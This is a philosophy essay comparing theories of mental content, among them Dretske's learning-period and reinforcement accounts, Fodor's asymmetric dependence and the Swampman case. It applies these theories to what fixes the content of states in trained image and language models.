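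The most serious objection is that the dependence itself needs explaining. Asked why foxes at dusk trigger her state only because dogs do, Nora would say that she takes them for dogs. But taking something for a dog already involves having a state that means "dog". Unless there is some other explanation, the theory assumes what it was supposed to explain. Artiga makes the same objection to Prinz's second condition, since trees would cause a person's "tree" concept in nearby worlds because that concept means "tree". Fodor could reply that the dependence might come from how Nora's eyes and brain work, which can be described without mentioning meaning. But he would then have to explain what makes the dog link the basic one, and her history with dogs is an obvious place to look.

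### What depends on the history

All four accounts agree that Nora's state means "dog", but they come apart when we change what happened to her.

| What happened to Nora | Reinforcement (Dretske, 1988) | First cause | Best test | Asymmetric dependence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The original story | "dog" | "dog" | "dog" | "dog" |
| The first thing to cause the state was a fox | "dog" | "fox" | "dog" | "dog" |
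| The three foxes licked her hand too | "dog or fox" | "dog" | "dog" | "dog" |
| She also saw one coyote, which caused the state | "dog" | "dog" | "coyote" | "dog" |
| Nothing: she is a copy that came into being a moment ago | no content yet | no content | no content yet | "dog" |

The three middle changes are small accidents, and most people would say that none of them should change what a ten-year-old means by "dog". Asymmetric dependence is the only account that none of them affects. The last row raises a different problem for accounts that rely on history, which is how to treat creatures and states without the right history. Two well-known objections are of this kind, one about states we are born with and one about a copy of a person with no past.

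### States we are born with

Suppose a rabbit is born with neurons that fire when it sees a dog and make it freeze. On its first day outdoors, it sees a garden statue of a dog and freezes. It seems to have made a mistake, but Dretske's 1981 account doesn't explain the mistake because the rabbit hasn't learned anything yet. No dog caused the state to form, and the best test requires counting past encounters, which the rabbit doesn't have. Fodor saw this gap in Dretske's account.

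The obvious reply is that evolution fixes the content of the rabbit's state, as learning did for Nora's. The rabbit's ancestors that froze when they saw dogs survived more often and passed on the wiring. The state's function is to indicate dogs, because dogs explain why rabbits now have it, so the state is in error when a statue triggers it. Dretske's 1988 account has the same pattern of explanation, but here it spans many generations.

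The reply brings back a familiar problem, because freezing at anything that looked like a dog would have saved the rabbits' ancestors just as well. So the state may mean "thing that looks like a dog". Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander replied that dogs kill rabbits and things that merely look like dogs don't. Nicholas Agar answered that "predator with certain features" explains better than "dog" why freezing saved the rabbits. Fodor also doubted that natural selection shapes the brain in such fine detail. It might produce a region that is good at recognizing faces, but it couldn't plausibly produce an inborn state for every concept, including skyscrapers and movie stars.

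This last point helps the historical accounts more than it hurts them. If we are born with few concepts, an account of learned concepts covers most of what we need to explain. Dretske, at least in 1988, also allowed that an inborn state can become a representation if reinforcement comes to *maintain* its control over some behavior. A rabbit that goes on freezing because freezing keeps working would meet this condition, but a newborn rabbit would not. Buckner sorts states into several tiers. Natural selection gives simple, inflexible states their content, basic association does so for a second tier, and learning from prediction errors does so for more flexible states.

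Dretske and Fodor also meant their conditions to be sufficient. Any state that meets them has content, but a state may have content for some other reason. So Dretske can accept that the rabbit misrepresents the statue without giving up his account of Nora. The objection then shows only that learning can't explain all error, which is a weaker conclusion than Fodor wanted. The drawback is that the rabbit's mistake and Nora's will have different explanations, even though they look like the same sort of mistake.

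### A copy with no past

In 1987 Donald Davidson imagined that lightning strikes a swamp and, by coincidence, produces an exact physical copy of him. The copy, Swampman, walks to Davidson's house and talks to his friends, and nobody notices a difference. Davidson concluded that the copy would have no thoughts, because it has never learned what any of its words are about. Many people find this hard to believe and treat the case as an objection to any account that makes content depend on the past.

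Suppose lightning copies Nora. The copy sees a dog and holds out her hand. She does the same when a fox appears at dusk, exactly as Nora would. According to the historical accounts, the copy wasn't wrong about the fox, because her state doesn't mean anything. On Fodor's theory she was wrong, since the links in her brain depend on each other just as Nora's do. Buckner's theory is in between. The copy would correct her errors in the same way as Nora, so her state would come to pick out dogs. But his definition requires *properly functioning* error correction and relies on simpler states whose content comes from evolution or earlier learning, and the copy has no history of either.

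One reply is that most philosophers already accept that exact copies can mean different things. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content*, people who explain content by functions tend to share this view with many others who think that what we refer to depends partly on our physical surroundings, our society or what we have learned. A copy of Nora on a planet where the lakes contained some other clear liquid would not be thinking about water. If surroundings can make this difference, it isn't absurd that the past can too. This shows the accounts aren't incoherent, but it doesn't quite remove the discomfort, because thinking about a different liquid is much less strange than having no thoughts at all.

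A defender can also deny that the case is a fair test. These accounts try to say what content is in the creatures that actually exist, as chemists found out what water is. We can imagine a clear, drinkable liquid that isn't H2O, but this doesn't refute the chemists. So it may not matter that we can imagine a thinker with no past, because there has never been one. This reply seems reasonable if history explains something about real creatures that we couldn't explain without it. Dretske's structuring causes are an example. Nora's state makes her hold out her hand because doing so worked with dogs. No past success explains why the copy does the same, and it is just luck that the copy's gesture suits dogs. Treating the two alike would overlook the role of past success in Nora's behaviour.

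Lalor (1998), in *Swampman, Etiology, and Content*, tries to allow that Swampman's states would come to have content while still requiring that content rest on structures that persist for a reason, one that gives them a function. On this view, Nora's copy presumably wouldn't need ten years of experience with dogs. Once a dog has licked her hand and this helps to keep the link in place, the link persists for a reason that involves dogs.

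Dretske's 1988 account also allows the copy's state to acquire content later, since reinforcement can maintain a link that was there from the start. The best test gives her state a reference as soon as she meets her first dog, although a fox seen at dusk would also give it one if she met the fox first. Prinz's account is the strictest, because a bolt of lightning caused the copy's state to form and no dog she meets later can change that.

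## What might fix the content of a trained model's states

Unlike Nora's copy, a trained model has a past, and its developers often still have the examples it was trained on. Copies of the model share that past, because their parameters come from the same training. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, use the swamp case to point out that language models didn't evolve, so a theory that ties content to evolution alone has trouble with them. They find more help in Nicholas Shea's view, which, like Dretske's (1988), allows the swamp creature to acquire content later by learning.

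Philosophers disagree about whether training fixes the content of a model's states. Some think it does, by giving them functions. Others think the content depends on what a state does in the finished model, or on the people who produced the data. Some doubt that the states have any content of their own.

### What training selects

The *loss* is a number that measures how far a model's output is from its training target. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, argue that training a model to lower the loss resembles natural selection closely enough to give the model's states functions. Parameters that reduce the loss tend to persist, as do traits that help an animal survive. They think it doesn't matter that mutations are random and adjustments to parameters are not, because both processes supply a goal and a difference between normal and abnormal ways of pursuing it.

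Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) defend a similar view in *The Vector Grounding Problem*. A state must carry information about something in the world, perhaps through a long chain of causes, and its history must give it the function of carrying that information. Error then works as it does in Dretske's 1988 account. If training kept the image model's "dog" state because it carried information about dogs, the state misrepresents the fox.

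Selection acts on the parameters, but the states that have content are the activations. The argument therefore works only if activations affect the output, since otherwise they couldn't have lowered the loss. Goldstein and Levinstein's main evidence for this is Othello-GPT, a language model that Li and colleagues trained in 2022 on lists of moves in the board game Othello, without the rules or a picture of the board. The researchers then trained a *probe*, a separate program that predicts something from a model's activations, to tell whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty, and it was wrong 1.7% of the time. A probe can pick up information that the model doesn't use, so they also changed the activations to correspond to a different board, and the model's predicted moves changed to fit that board.

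This is good evidence that the model uses the activations. It is weaker evidence about their exact content because several properties may have been equally useful in training, as with the bird that snaps at flies. Landau and Keren suggest looking at which later parts of the system use a state, and what for.

### What a state does in the finished model

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, discuss a puzzle that psychologists have given to young children and chimpanzees. The child sees two pairs of objects and has to say whether the pairs are alike in showing sameness or difference. Two diamonds match two smiling faces, because the objects in each pair are the same. Two diamonds don't match a smiling face and a frowning one. A simple program could solve the puzzle in three steps:

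1. check whether the first two objects are the same;
2. check whether the second two are the same;
3. check whether the two answers agree.

A neural network that solves the puzzle might work quite differently inside. To find out, researchers look for a *causal abstraction*, a simpler model whose steps correspond to parts of the network, so that changing one of those parts has the same effect as changing the matching step. In 2024, Geiger and others showed that the three-step program is a causal abstraction of a network that solves the puzzle. They couldn't match the steps to groups of neurons directly, but could match them to combinations of activations.

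On this account, a network's state represents that two faces have the same expression if it carries that information, the network uses it to do the task, and the state could misrepresent the faces. Suppose both faces are smiling, but we set the state by hand to the value for "different". The state is then wrong, and if the rest of the network is working normally, the network's answer will be wrong too.

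None of these conditions requires training. If a random number generator happened to produce the same parameters, the states would have the same contents, so the swamp case isn't a problem for this account. But the account doesn't explain the contents it starts from. To keep the discussion simple, Geiger and colleagues assume that the inputs already stand for faces and the output for an answer.

Ordinary errors also bring back the disjunction problem. Suppose the network treats one particular pair of different faces as the same. We would like to say that it misrepresents them, but a slightly longer program, whose second step answers "same" for identical faces and for this one pair, fits the network perfectly, and under that program the network made no mistake. Geiger and colleagues reply that we may have reason to prefer the simpler program even though it fits less well, for example because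 it predicts more successfully, or because the larger system treats the odd answer as an error and tends to correct it. Scientists do prefer simpler explanations, but if simplicity is the only reason to choose the simpler program, what counts as the network's mistake depends on what makes a good explanation for us.

### Where the labels came from

Cappelen and Dever (2021), in *Making AI Intelligible*, tell a story in which a bank turns down Lucie's mortgage application because a neural network called SmartCredit scored her 550. She asks what makes "550" an assessment of her creditworthiness. The bank can show her a diagram of the network's roughly 150,000 connections, but this doesn't help. The network's training history is more useful. SmartCredit's programmers had millions of old cases, each scored by a human credit assessor, and trained the network until its scores came close to the assessors'.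 Trained on different data, the same network might have evaluated political affiliation instead.

Cappelen and Dever are *externalists*, who think a system's content depends on things outside it. They consider existing externalist theories too closely fitted to humans, so they look for more abstract versions that could also cover AI. For SmartCredit's outputs, they start with Kripke's theory of names, in which a name refers to whatever its chain of past uses leads back to. SmartCredit's scores would then be about credit risk because of the history that connects them with the assessors' judgments.

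*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) summarizes Mandelkern and Linzen's similar proposal about language models. You can refer to the mathematician Peano or the Andromeda galaxy without having perceived them, because you belong to a community with a history of using those names. A model trained on that community's writing may inherit the reference in much the same way.

Both proposals seem to suit a model's outputs better than its inner states. Lucie points to a neuron in the middle of SmartCredit whose first output is 13,483 and asks what this number means about her. The assessors never scored that neuron, and the bank tells her that its output means nothing by itself. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) raises the related objection that inherited reference doesn't yet explain what organization inside a model allows the reference to guide the model's behavior.

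### Content that an interpreter supplies

Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued in 2020 that a model trained only on text can't learn meaning, and illustrated this with a story. Two English speakers on separate islands send each other telegraph messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable and learns the patterns in the messages, then breaks the cable and answers one of the speakers itself. It may send sensible replies about coconuts, but it has nothing to connect the word "coconut" with. Coelho Mollo and Millière, who reject Bender and Koller's conclusion, take the story to suggest that the people who read the replies supply all the meaning.

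Wu (2026), in *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis*, describes Frances Egan's view as holding that theorists posit contents, and that states don't have them independently of the theorist. This would apply to any system, including a brain. So the image model's state might mean "dog" to someone explaining how the model labels photographs, and "animal with a certain outline" to someone explaining why it fails at night. If we accept this, there may be no further fact about whether the model was wrong about the fox. Wu replies that we would still have to explain what makes some physical systems suitable for this kind of interpretation.

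Wu also thinks it is unclear whether language models ever became representing systems. They encode statistical regularities, but Wu is interested in a stronger kind of representation, in which a mistake is a failure within the system's own organization and not just for an observer. The image model on the night camera gets no signal when it mistakes a fox for a dog, so it is hard to see how it could meet this condition.

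Huh and colleagues (2024) proposed that as models improve, their states come to arrange the same inputs in similar ways, because the models are all converging on the structure of the same reality. Landau and Keren reply that this similarity can't settle what the states represent, because it doesn't solve the disjunction problem. Two models that both group foxes at dusk with dogs could agree perfectly, and we still wouldn't know whether both were mistaken or both represented a broader category. Some of the agreement may also be accidental. When Gröger and colleagues (2026) corrected for the greater number of chance correlations in larger models, many of the reported similarities disappeared.

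The states might also have contents that don't match human concepts. Coelho Mollo and Millière take this possibility seriously in a 2026 blog post, also called *The Vector Grounding Problem*, because models learn so differently from us. The state we call "dog" might represent a category that includes some foxes and was useful for lowering the loss. The model would then be right about the fox, even if an interpreter thought it had made a mistake.

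### The learning period, applied to a model

These accounts use several of Dretske's ideas, but the learning period does little work in any of them. Goldstein and Levinstein mention it in a footnote. If we let the training distribution take the place of the child's lessons, Dretske's 1981 view says that a model's state means "F" when:

1. every time the state occurred in the relevant part of training, the input came from something that was F;
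2. this was no coincidence, so that the probability of F, given the state, was 1;
3. the state carried no more specific information about that thing than that it was F.

After training, the state misrepresents whenever it occurs without F. Which part of training is the relevant one is a separate difficulty.

Suppose the image model's state occurred for 5,000 training photographs, 4,990 of dogs and 10 of wolves. If whatever triggered the state in training fixes its content, that content is "dog or wolf", and the model would be right to respond the same way to a wolf on the night camera. It would still be wrong about the fox, because no fox triggered the state in training. But if training gives states functions, the model's responses to wolves can be errors too, since responding to them as dogs presumably raised the loss.

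The third condition causes trouble, because all the photographs were taken in daylight. The state therefore carried the information that there was a dog or wolf *in daylight*, which is more specific, and the model would be wrong about every dog photographed at night. Dretske could reply, as he did about oxygen, that the daylight had nothing to do with the model's response. We might be able to show this by darkening some of the photographs, but the model didn't learn from the darkened versions.

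Wu thinks Dretske's account has a problem with the learning period, because a learner can acquire the function of responding to birds only if its parts are already arranged so that a state can have such a function. This may be less of a problem for networks, because engineers build the layers that will use a state before training starts. But if the explanation depends on what the engineers meant those layers to do, it violates the naturalistic constraint.

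### The dog or the word "dog"

The image model learned from photographs of dogs, but a language model that trains only on text never encounters a dog or a picture of one. The immediate causes of its states are strings of words, so we need a reason to think that any of these states means "dog" and not something about words.

This is partly the old problem that the pattern on the retina also comes between the dog and the brain. But when I see a dog, there is usually a dog there, whereas people often write about things that are absent, past, possible or fictional, as Williams (2025) notes in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* Suppose a state in a language model occurred 1,000 times during training, and we found out how each passage came to be written.

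| What was true when the state occurred | Occurrences | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The passage contained "dog", "puppy", "spaniel" or another word from a certain list | 1,000 | 1 |
| The passage contained the word "dog" | 800 | 0.8 |
| The writer was describing a real dog | 600 | 0.6 |
| There was a dog near the writer | 50 | 0.05 |

On the learning-period view, this state means that the passage contains a word from the list. That is different from meaning "dog", and slightly different from meaning "the word 'dog'". Dretske's xerox principle leads to the same conclusion, because the link between dogs and writing about dogs is weak. The model could still make mistakes, but only about text. If you see a fox and type "a dog just ran into the hedge", the model's state is correct even though you are wrong about the animal.

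A defender could say that this asks too much. Someone reading a novel can think of a dog when none is present, so the state might be about dogs without meaning that a dog is there. That seems right, but then Dretske's account can't explain what connects the state with dogs, and we need another explanation.

Goldstein and Levinstein suggest a long causal chain in which cats cause people to write about cats, and the writing causes states in the model. They add that a causal theory should allow for more than one sort of connection. A barometer represents a coming storm although neither causes the other, since a drop in air pressure causes both. These points show that the states have some connection with cats, but they don't explain why a state represents cats and not the text that comes later in the chain.

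Coelho Mollo and Millière compare the model to people who have never been near enriched uranium but have heard or read about it. These people's thoughts are still about uranium, though they depend on other people's knowledge. A state can get its meaning with the help of others and still have that meaning independently of any interpreter. But most people who read about uranium have already seen and touched other metals, whereas a text-only model has only testimony. Coelho Mollo and Millière acknowledge in the 2026 post that this is a substantial difference. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) goes further, arguing that text contains the relations between concepts but not their content, which the receiver's senses supply. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’?*, accepts that the connection between a representation and things in the world is what matters, but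 argues that the problem remains unsolved.

Piantadosi and Hill deny that meaning has to come from a connection with things. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes their view that a concept's meaning lies largely in its relations to other concepts. Nobody perceives justice or a prime number, and a model can learn from text how such concepts are related. Their view is plausible for "prime number" and for words like "and". For "dog", Coelho Mollo and Millière object that indefinitely many networks of concepts are equally coherent, and something has to pick out the one that fits our world.

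Some researchers have looked for the connection in the structure of the states. Abdou and colleagues found in 2021 that language models' activations for color words modestly resemble the way people perceive colors, so that similar colors tend to produce similar activations. Gurnee and Tegmark found that a probe could read the rough location of a place from a model's activations. Williams replies that correspondences like these are easy to find. They might be coincidences, or the states might correspond to patterns in language that happen to resemble patterns in the world. For a correspondence to fix content, the model's use of it has to explain why the model succeeds at some task. *World Properties without World Models* (2026) develops the worry about patterns in language. Stories about grief share much of their vocabulary even if they never use the word "grief". Similarly, texts about neighboring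 cities presumably mention many of the same rivers and roads, which might be enough for a probe to place the cities on a map.

The argument from selection is stronger for chatbots, which are usually trained further after they have learned to predict text. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, people rank several answers to the same prompt, partly by how truthful they are. A second model learns to predict these rankings, and further training adjusts the chatbot's parameters so that its answers get higher predicted rankings. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that this gives some of the chatbot's states a function that involves the world, because whether an answer about dogs is true depends on dogs. On this view, a false answer is a failure to perform that function, and so a misrepresentation. The states can have this function without performing it very often, just as a prey animal's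 alarm can have the function of detecting predators even though harmless things regularly set it off.

However, people can only reward answers they believe to be true. Suppose they approve of 100 answers, of which 95 are true. "Something people will accept" then fits the rewards better than "true", and the two descriptions pick out different answers wherever the people share a false belief. Dretske's 1988 account faces a similar difficulty about friendly dogs.

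Prediction alone may also be enough to fix content in some cases. Goldstein and Levinstein argue that representing physics would help a model to predict the words in a physics textbook, so training could select states that represent the world as a means to predicting text. Coelho Mollo and Millière are more cautious and think this is most plausible for board games. Dretske's definition helps to explain why. Given the rules of Othello, a list of moves determines the position on the board with a probability of 1, whereas a sentence about a dog doesn't determine anything about a dog. Different orders of moves can also lead to the same position, and if the model's state is the same for all of them, it carries information about the position and not the order. Still, a skeptic can say that the state represents "one of the lists of moves that lead here", which is true in exactly the same cases.

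Goldstein and Levinstein point out that many models already combine images with text, so skepticism based on a lack of senses doesn't apply to them. Coelho Mollo and Millière think training on images is neither necessary nor sufficient to fix the content of a model's states. They imagine a network that learns to predict the next few seconds of recordings from implants, which capture everything millions of people see, hear and do from birth. The network would have rich links between sights, sounds and movements, but it would still only be predicting recordings, as a language model predicts text.

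In their 2026 post, they are more optimistic about models that learn to control robots from images, instructions and records of movement. Training keeps at least some of these models' states because they help choose actions that change the world in the right way. A state that helps a robot pick up cups will usually have occurred in training when a cup was in front of the camera, so a count like the one in the table would come much closer to favoring the content "cup" over any word for a cup.

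## Does learning have an end?

On Dretske's 1981 account, a state's content depends on what caused it during learning, so we need to know when learning stops. Fodor argued that there is no day when we finish practicing with a symbol and begin to use it "in earnest". He considered an idealized learning period, but found it hard to believe that it could be exact enough to settle which of the learner's thoughts are true and which are false.

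Suppose a child's "bird" state occurs 20 times a week for four weeks. In the first week, birds cause all 20 occurrences. An airplane causes one in the second week, a kite causes one in the third, and airplanes cause two in the fourth. Birds cause all the rest.

| Learning ends after | Content of the state | Errors in the four weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Week 1 | "bird" | 4 |
| Week 2 | "bird or airplane" | 1 |
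| Week 3 | "bird, airplane or kite" | 0 |

The child has the same brain, surroundings and behavior in every row. Only the date we picked differs, and it determines whether the child was wrong four times, once or never.

Fodor gave this objection little weight, calling it and his complaint about inborn states "mere limbering up" for his argument about things that never appear in the lessons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also treats it as a relatively technical point, but adds that children's correct and incorrect uses of a word are thoroughly mixed and that learning may be lifelong. The table suggests that the problem is serious, at least for the 1981 account.

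### Vague boundaries

Many useful distinctions have no sharp boundary. Nobody can name the day a girl becomes an adult, but a six-year-old is clearly a child and her grandmother clearly isn't. A defender of Dretske can say the same about learning. Some occurrences of a representation fall in a gray area, but the grandmother finished learning about birds long ago, so if she takes an airplane for a bird, she is wrong.

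If it is unsettled whether week 2 belonged to learning, it is also unsettled whether the state means "bird" or "bird or airplane". The state keeps whichever content it acquired, so sixty years later it is still unsettled whether the grandmother is wrong about the airplane. Adulthood is different, because we can be unsure when someone grew up and still have no doubt that she is an adult at seventy.

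Lawmakers deal with vague boundaries by choosing a date, such as an eighteenth birthday. But if we chose a date for the end of learning, what the child's state means would depend on our purposes. Choosing a date would also fit poorly with the rest of Dretske's theory. He refused to let a signal carry information at any probability below 1, partly because he thought any lower threshold would be arbitrary.

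Slater (1990), in *Naturalizing Semantics*, raises a similar worry about Dretske's later work, where a sign only has to be reliable in its own neighborhood. A ringing doorbell is a sign that someone is at the door. Slater imagines a retired psychologist who trains pigeons to push doorbells and releases more and more of them. At some point the bell stops being a sign of a person, but that point depends on who is listening. A woman who badly wants a visit from a cosmetics seller might still treat the bell as a sign of a person when pigeons ring it often. If the end of learning also depends on someone's interests, we can't say whether the child made a mistake without saying whose.

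### An ideal learning period

Physicists often ignore friction when they calculate how far something will slide. This is harmless because the less friction there is, the closer the real distance comes to the calculated one. Similarly, perhaps we could describe a perfect course of lessons, with no errors and a definite end, and treat real children's learning as close enough to it.

Dretske's rule requires a perfect record. One airplane among 1,000 occurrences changes the content to "bird or airplane", just as one among 40 does. A child can come arbitrarily close to a perfect record without getting any closer to having a state that means "bird".

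Fodor granted, for the sake of argument, that the learner makes no errors and that a whistle blows when training is over, but he thought the account still failed.

### Content that firms up

A third possibility is that content becomes settled gradually. If the child's state has occurred 40 times and an airplane caused one of those occurrences, the share caused by birds is 0.975. If it has occurred 4,000 times, one airplane lowers the share only to 0.99975. Each new occurrence counts for less, so the content could become stable without doing so on any particular day. This fits how we judge children. When a two-year-old points at a horse and says "dog", most parents would hesitate to say whether she has made a mistake or just has a broader idea of dogs than they do.

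However, the wrong content has the highest share. Birds or airplanes cause all 4,000 occurrences, so "bird or airplane" has a share of 1, which is higher than the share for "bird". The same is true at every other stage. If the best correlation determines content, the state ends up meaning "bird or airplane".

The proposal works better with Dretske's 1988 account, in which only the dogs' licks strengthen the link between Nora's state and her outstretched hand. The function can start weak and grow stronger without the foxes ever becoming part of it. This implies that Nora's earliest mistakes were only partly mistakes, which seems acceptable. The boundary objection is therefore much more serious for the 1981 account than for the 1988 one.

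### How continued learning might help

In his 1986 paper *Misrepresentation*, Dretske argued that continued learning makes error possible. He started with some marine bacteria, which can't learn. They contain tiny magnets that line them up with the earth's magnetic field. In the northern hemisphere the field slopes downward, so following it takes the bacteria into the mud, away from oxygen, which is toxic to them. Someone with a bar magnet can lure them to the surface, where they die.

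It is hard to say whether the bacteria have misrepresented anything. If the function of their magnets is to indicate where the oxygen-free water is, the bacteria have misrepresented its location. But if the function is only to indicate the direction of the surrounding magnetic field, the magnets worked correctly. Dretske thought the more modest description was at least as good, and that creatures this simple have no clear ability to misrepresent.

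An animal that learns new cues is different, he argued. In Nora's case the argument would go like this:

1. At first, Nora's state occurs only when she sees a dog.
2. She often hears barking when a dog is there, and in time barking alone triggers the state. Later, so does the jingle of a collar.
3. No look or sound has gone with the state all along, since the set of things that trigger it keeps growing.
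4. So indicating a particular look or sound can't have been the state's function all along.
5. Each new cue was added because it went with dogs, so the state has gone with dogs throughout.
6. The state therefore has the function of indicating dogs. When a bunch of keys jingles in the hall and triggers it, Nora misrepresents what is there.

This argument uses Fodor's complaint as a premise, since it depends on the list of cues never being complete. It also explains why the state means "dog" and not "dog-look", which was a problem for Fodor's own theory.

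Dan Lloyd's theory shows how much Dretske's argument depends on learning. *Lloyd's Dialectical Theory of Representation* (Aizawa, 1994) explains that Lloyd kept Dretske's idea of several input channels but dropped the learning. Lloyd's example is Squint, a simple device with two light detectors that point in slightly different directions. Squint moves only when both detectors fire, which can happen because of one light in the area they both cover or two lights, one in each detector's separate area. The cues never change, because both detectors fire whenever Squint moves, so Dretske's argument can't exclude the content "both detectors are firing". Lloyd has to narrow the content down by allowing only single natural events and choosing the most probable of them.

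The first of Slater's two objections to Dretske's argument is that it isn't clear what it means for a cue not to be constant. It might mean that the animal *could* learn new cues. But suppose an animal could have learned others and, in a sheltered life, never did. One look has always accompanied its state, and it is hard to see why the state couldn't mean that look. Alternatively, it might mean that the cues *did* change. Then the argument covers only animals whose cues have changed, not every animal that can learn.

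Dretske could accept the second reading, since most animals that can learn do learn. But this brings back the boundary, because Nora's state would presumably have meant "dog-look" until the day she learned to recognize barking. Slater also asks how long a correlation must last to fix a meaning, and why a state whose cues change slowly shouldn't have a different meaning in each period.

Slater's other objection is to the fifth step. Every new cue does go with dogs if we define learning as picking up only genuine signs. She calls a creature that learns this way the *Perfect Learner*, and points out that real animals aren't like this. They come to avoid a harmless food because its taste was unfamiliar, and they keep avoiding things long after the danger has gone. If Nora came to associate the neighbor's keys with dogs for no good reason, her state would have a cue that was never a sign of a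 dog.

Slater's account of experiments by Robert Rescorla shows that animals can also ignore a genuine sign. Two groups of rats heard a tone that was always accompanied by a shock, and one group also got shocks without the tone. This group received more shocks overall, but the tone didn't stop them from pressing a bar, whereas it did stop the other group. By Dretske's definition the tone carried the information that a shock was coming, since the probability of a shock, given the tone, was 1. The rats seem to have been sensitive to how much the tone changed the probability of a shock. This is a sensible way to learn, and it probably filters out many useless cues, so it helps Dretske somewhat, but it doesn't give him the guarantee that his fifth step needs.

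### Mistakes that everyone makes while learning

If learners pick up false cues, they make errors while their states are still getting their content. The 1981 account can't describe these as errors, though the 1988 account can describe some of them that way, such as Nora's three foxes. Mendelovici (2012), in *Reliable Misrepresentation and Tracking Theories of Mental Representation*, argues that the problem is more general. On *tracking theories*, a state represents whatever causes it or correlates with it in certain favored conditions. So whatever those conditions are, the state can't be wrong in them.

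This leaves room for occasional mistakes in other conditions, but not for *reliable misrepresentation*. A state reliably misrepresents a property if it represents things as having the property, most or all of those things lack it, and the same mistake recurs in the same circumstances. Mendelovici compares this with a test such as the SAT, which might give a student similar scores on different days without predicting how the student will do in college.

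Her main example is color. Some philosophers think that objects have no colors of the sort we seem to see, only surfaces that reflect light in various ways. If they are right, we are wrong whenever we see something as red. But the mistake is useful, because you can find your car in a parking lot by looking for the red one, as long as it looks red every time. Similarly, our experiences of sweet and bitter could help us choose sugary foods and avoid toxic ones, even if nothing in the food resembled the taste.

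On Dretske's 1988 account, a state can't get the function of indicating redness unless something red once triggered it and a reward followed. If nothing is red, this never happened. Instead, a way of reflecting light triggered the state and made it useful, so the state indicates that way of reflecting light and is usually correct. The theory could allow the state to misrepresent things as red if the world once had colors and lost them. But states that formed after the change would get their content from reflected light, so the error would not be passed on.

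A defender can accept that color experiences represent ways of reflecting light. Mendelovici objects that a theory of representation shouldn't be enough to settle whether objects have colors, and this seems fair. She doesn't claim that they have none. The objection is weaker in Nora's case. If every animal in her lessons had been a fox, few people would insist that her state meant "dog" and that she had been wrong every time.

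### Which stage of a model's training counts

Models seem to have a clear end to learning, which Fodor thought children lacked. Training changes a model's parameters, but at some point the developers usually stop training and *freeze* the parameters, and the training log records exactly when. After that, nothing the model does changes its parameters unless the developers train it again.

But training usually has several stages, and each of them could be the learning period. A language model's *pretraining* is its long first stage of predicting text. *Fine-tuning* is further training on a smaller set of examples, often for a particular task. *Reinforcement learning* adjusts the parameters to earn higher scores from a person or a program. Developers may later update the model with new data. Suppose a company takes an image model through some of these stages:

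- In pretraining, the model's "dog" state occurs for 10,000 photographs, 9,900 of dogs and 100 of foxes.
- In fine-tuning, it occurs for 5,000 photographs, all of dogs.
- The company freezes the parameters and installs the model in a camera by a wood. The state occurs 50 times there, for 45 dogs and 5 foxes.
- A month later, the company trains the model again on those 50 photographs, with the correct labels.

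On Dretske's 1981 account, the content depends on which of these stages we count.

| Learning period | Share of dogs | Content | The 5 foxes by the wood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 9,900 of 10,000 | "dog or fox" | correct |
| Fine-tuning | 5,000 of 5,000 | "dog" | errors |
| Both | 14,900 of 15,000 | "dog or fox" | correct |
| Both, and the update | 14,945 of 15,050 | "dog or fox" | correct |

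Counting only fine-tuning as learning gives the answer we would expect, but it is odd to ignore pretraining, which probably did most to form the state. If only pretraining counts, the developers can't later change what the state means, even by fine-tuning the model specifically to change what it responds to. If later updates also count, the model's responses to the five foxes are errors on the night the foxes walk past, but a month later they become part of the learning that fixes what the state means.

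The choice matters less if training gives states functions. The 100 foxes in pretraining presumably raised the loss, so responses to them were errors whichever stage we pick. The choice still matters when the stages reward different things. Many people have written, falsely, that red makes bulls angry. A model that predicts text well should predict this claim where people tend to make it. If a later stage rewards true answers, the same tendency becomes a fault. We can't say whether a state that leads the model to repeat the claim is working properly until we know which stage gave it its function.

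### Mistakes on the training examples

A model can be wrong about examples it was trained on. Suppose the "dog" state still occurs for 40 foxes in the training set at the end of training, although they are labeled "fox". The 1981 account treats these foxes like the wolves among the dog photographs, so it counts the model as right about them. That would mean no model can misrepresent its own training data, which is hard to accept. Developers measure these failures and would say the model hasn't finished learning.

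On the view that training gives states functions, the 40 responses are errors, but a high loss isn't what makes them errors. Labels can be wrong too:

| Photograph | Label | The "dog" state occurs | Loss | Misrepresentation? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fox | "fox" | yes | high | yes |
| Dog | "fox", by mistake | yes | high | no |
| Fox | "dog", by mistake | yes | low | yes, if such labels are rare |

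The state has its function because responding to dogs generally lowered the loss, so one bad label doesn't change what it should respond to. But if the labelers called every fox at dusk a dog, responding to those foxes would have lowered the loss just as consistently. The state would then have the function of indicating dogs and foxes at dusk, and the model would be right to respond to those foxes. This is Mendelovici's problem again, because the labelers' consistent mistake would not count as a mistake in the model. The model could still be wrong if its state inherited its content from what the labelers meant by "dog", but then the labelers' thoughts would fix the content rather than the model's training.

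A bad prediction in training often isn't evidence that a language model has misrepresented anything. If a passage begins "My dog's name is", even a model that represented dogs perfectly would usually fail to predict the name.

### Learning after the parameters are frozen

Some learning can continue after the parameters are frozen. A language model can pick up a pattern from examples in its prompt, the text it receives before it answers, and use that pattern in its answer. Researchers call this *in-context learning*. The parameters stay the same, but the activations depend on everything in the prompt so far.

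Park, Lee, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning of Representations*, tested whether the prompt can change how a model represents familiar words. They arranged 16 ordinary words, such as "apple" and "bird", in a four-by-four grid. They then gave Llama 3.1 8B, a language model from Meta, long lists of the words but not the grid itself. Each list was a random walk on the grid, so each word was a neighbor of the one before. As the lists got longer, the activations for the words rearranged fairly suddenly to match the grid, so that neighbors had similar activations. When the researchers tried the days of the week, arranged in a ring in a scrambled order, that order appeared in the activations, but the usual order remained dominant.

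The model may not have worked out the grid. In a random walk, words that are neighbors on the grid often appear next to each other in the sequence. If the activation for each word mixes in something from the word before, the activations for neighbors might become similar without the model having any map of the whole grid.

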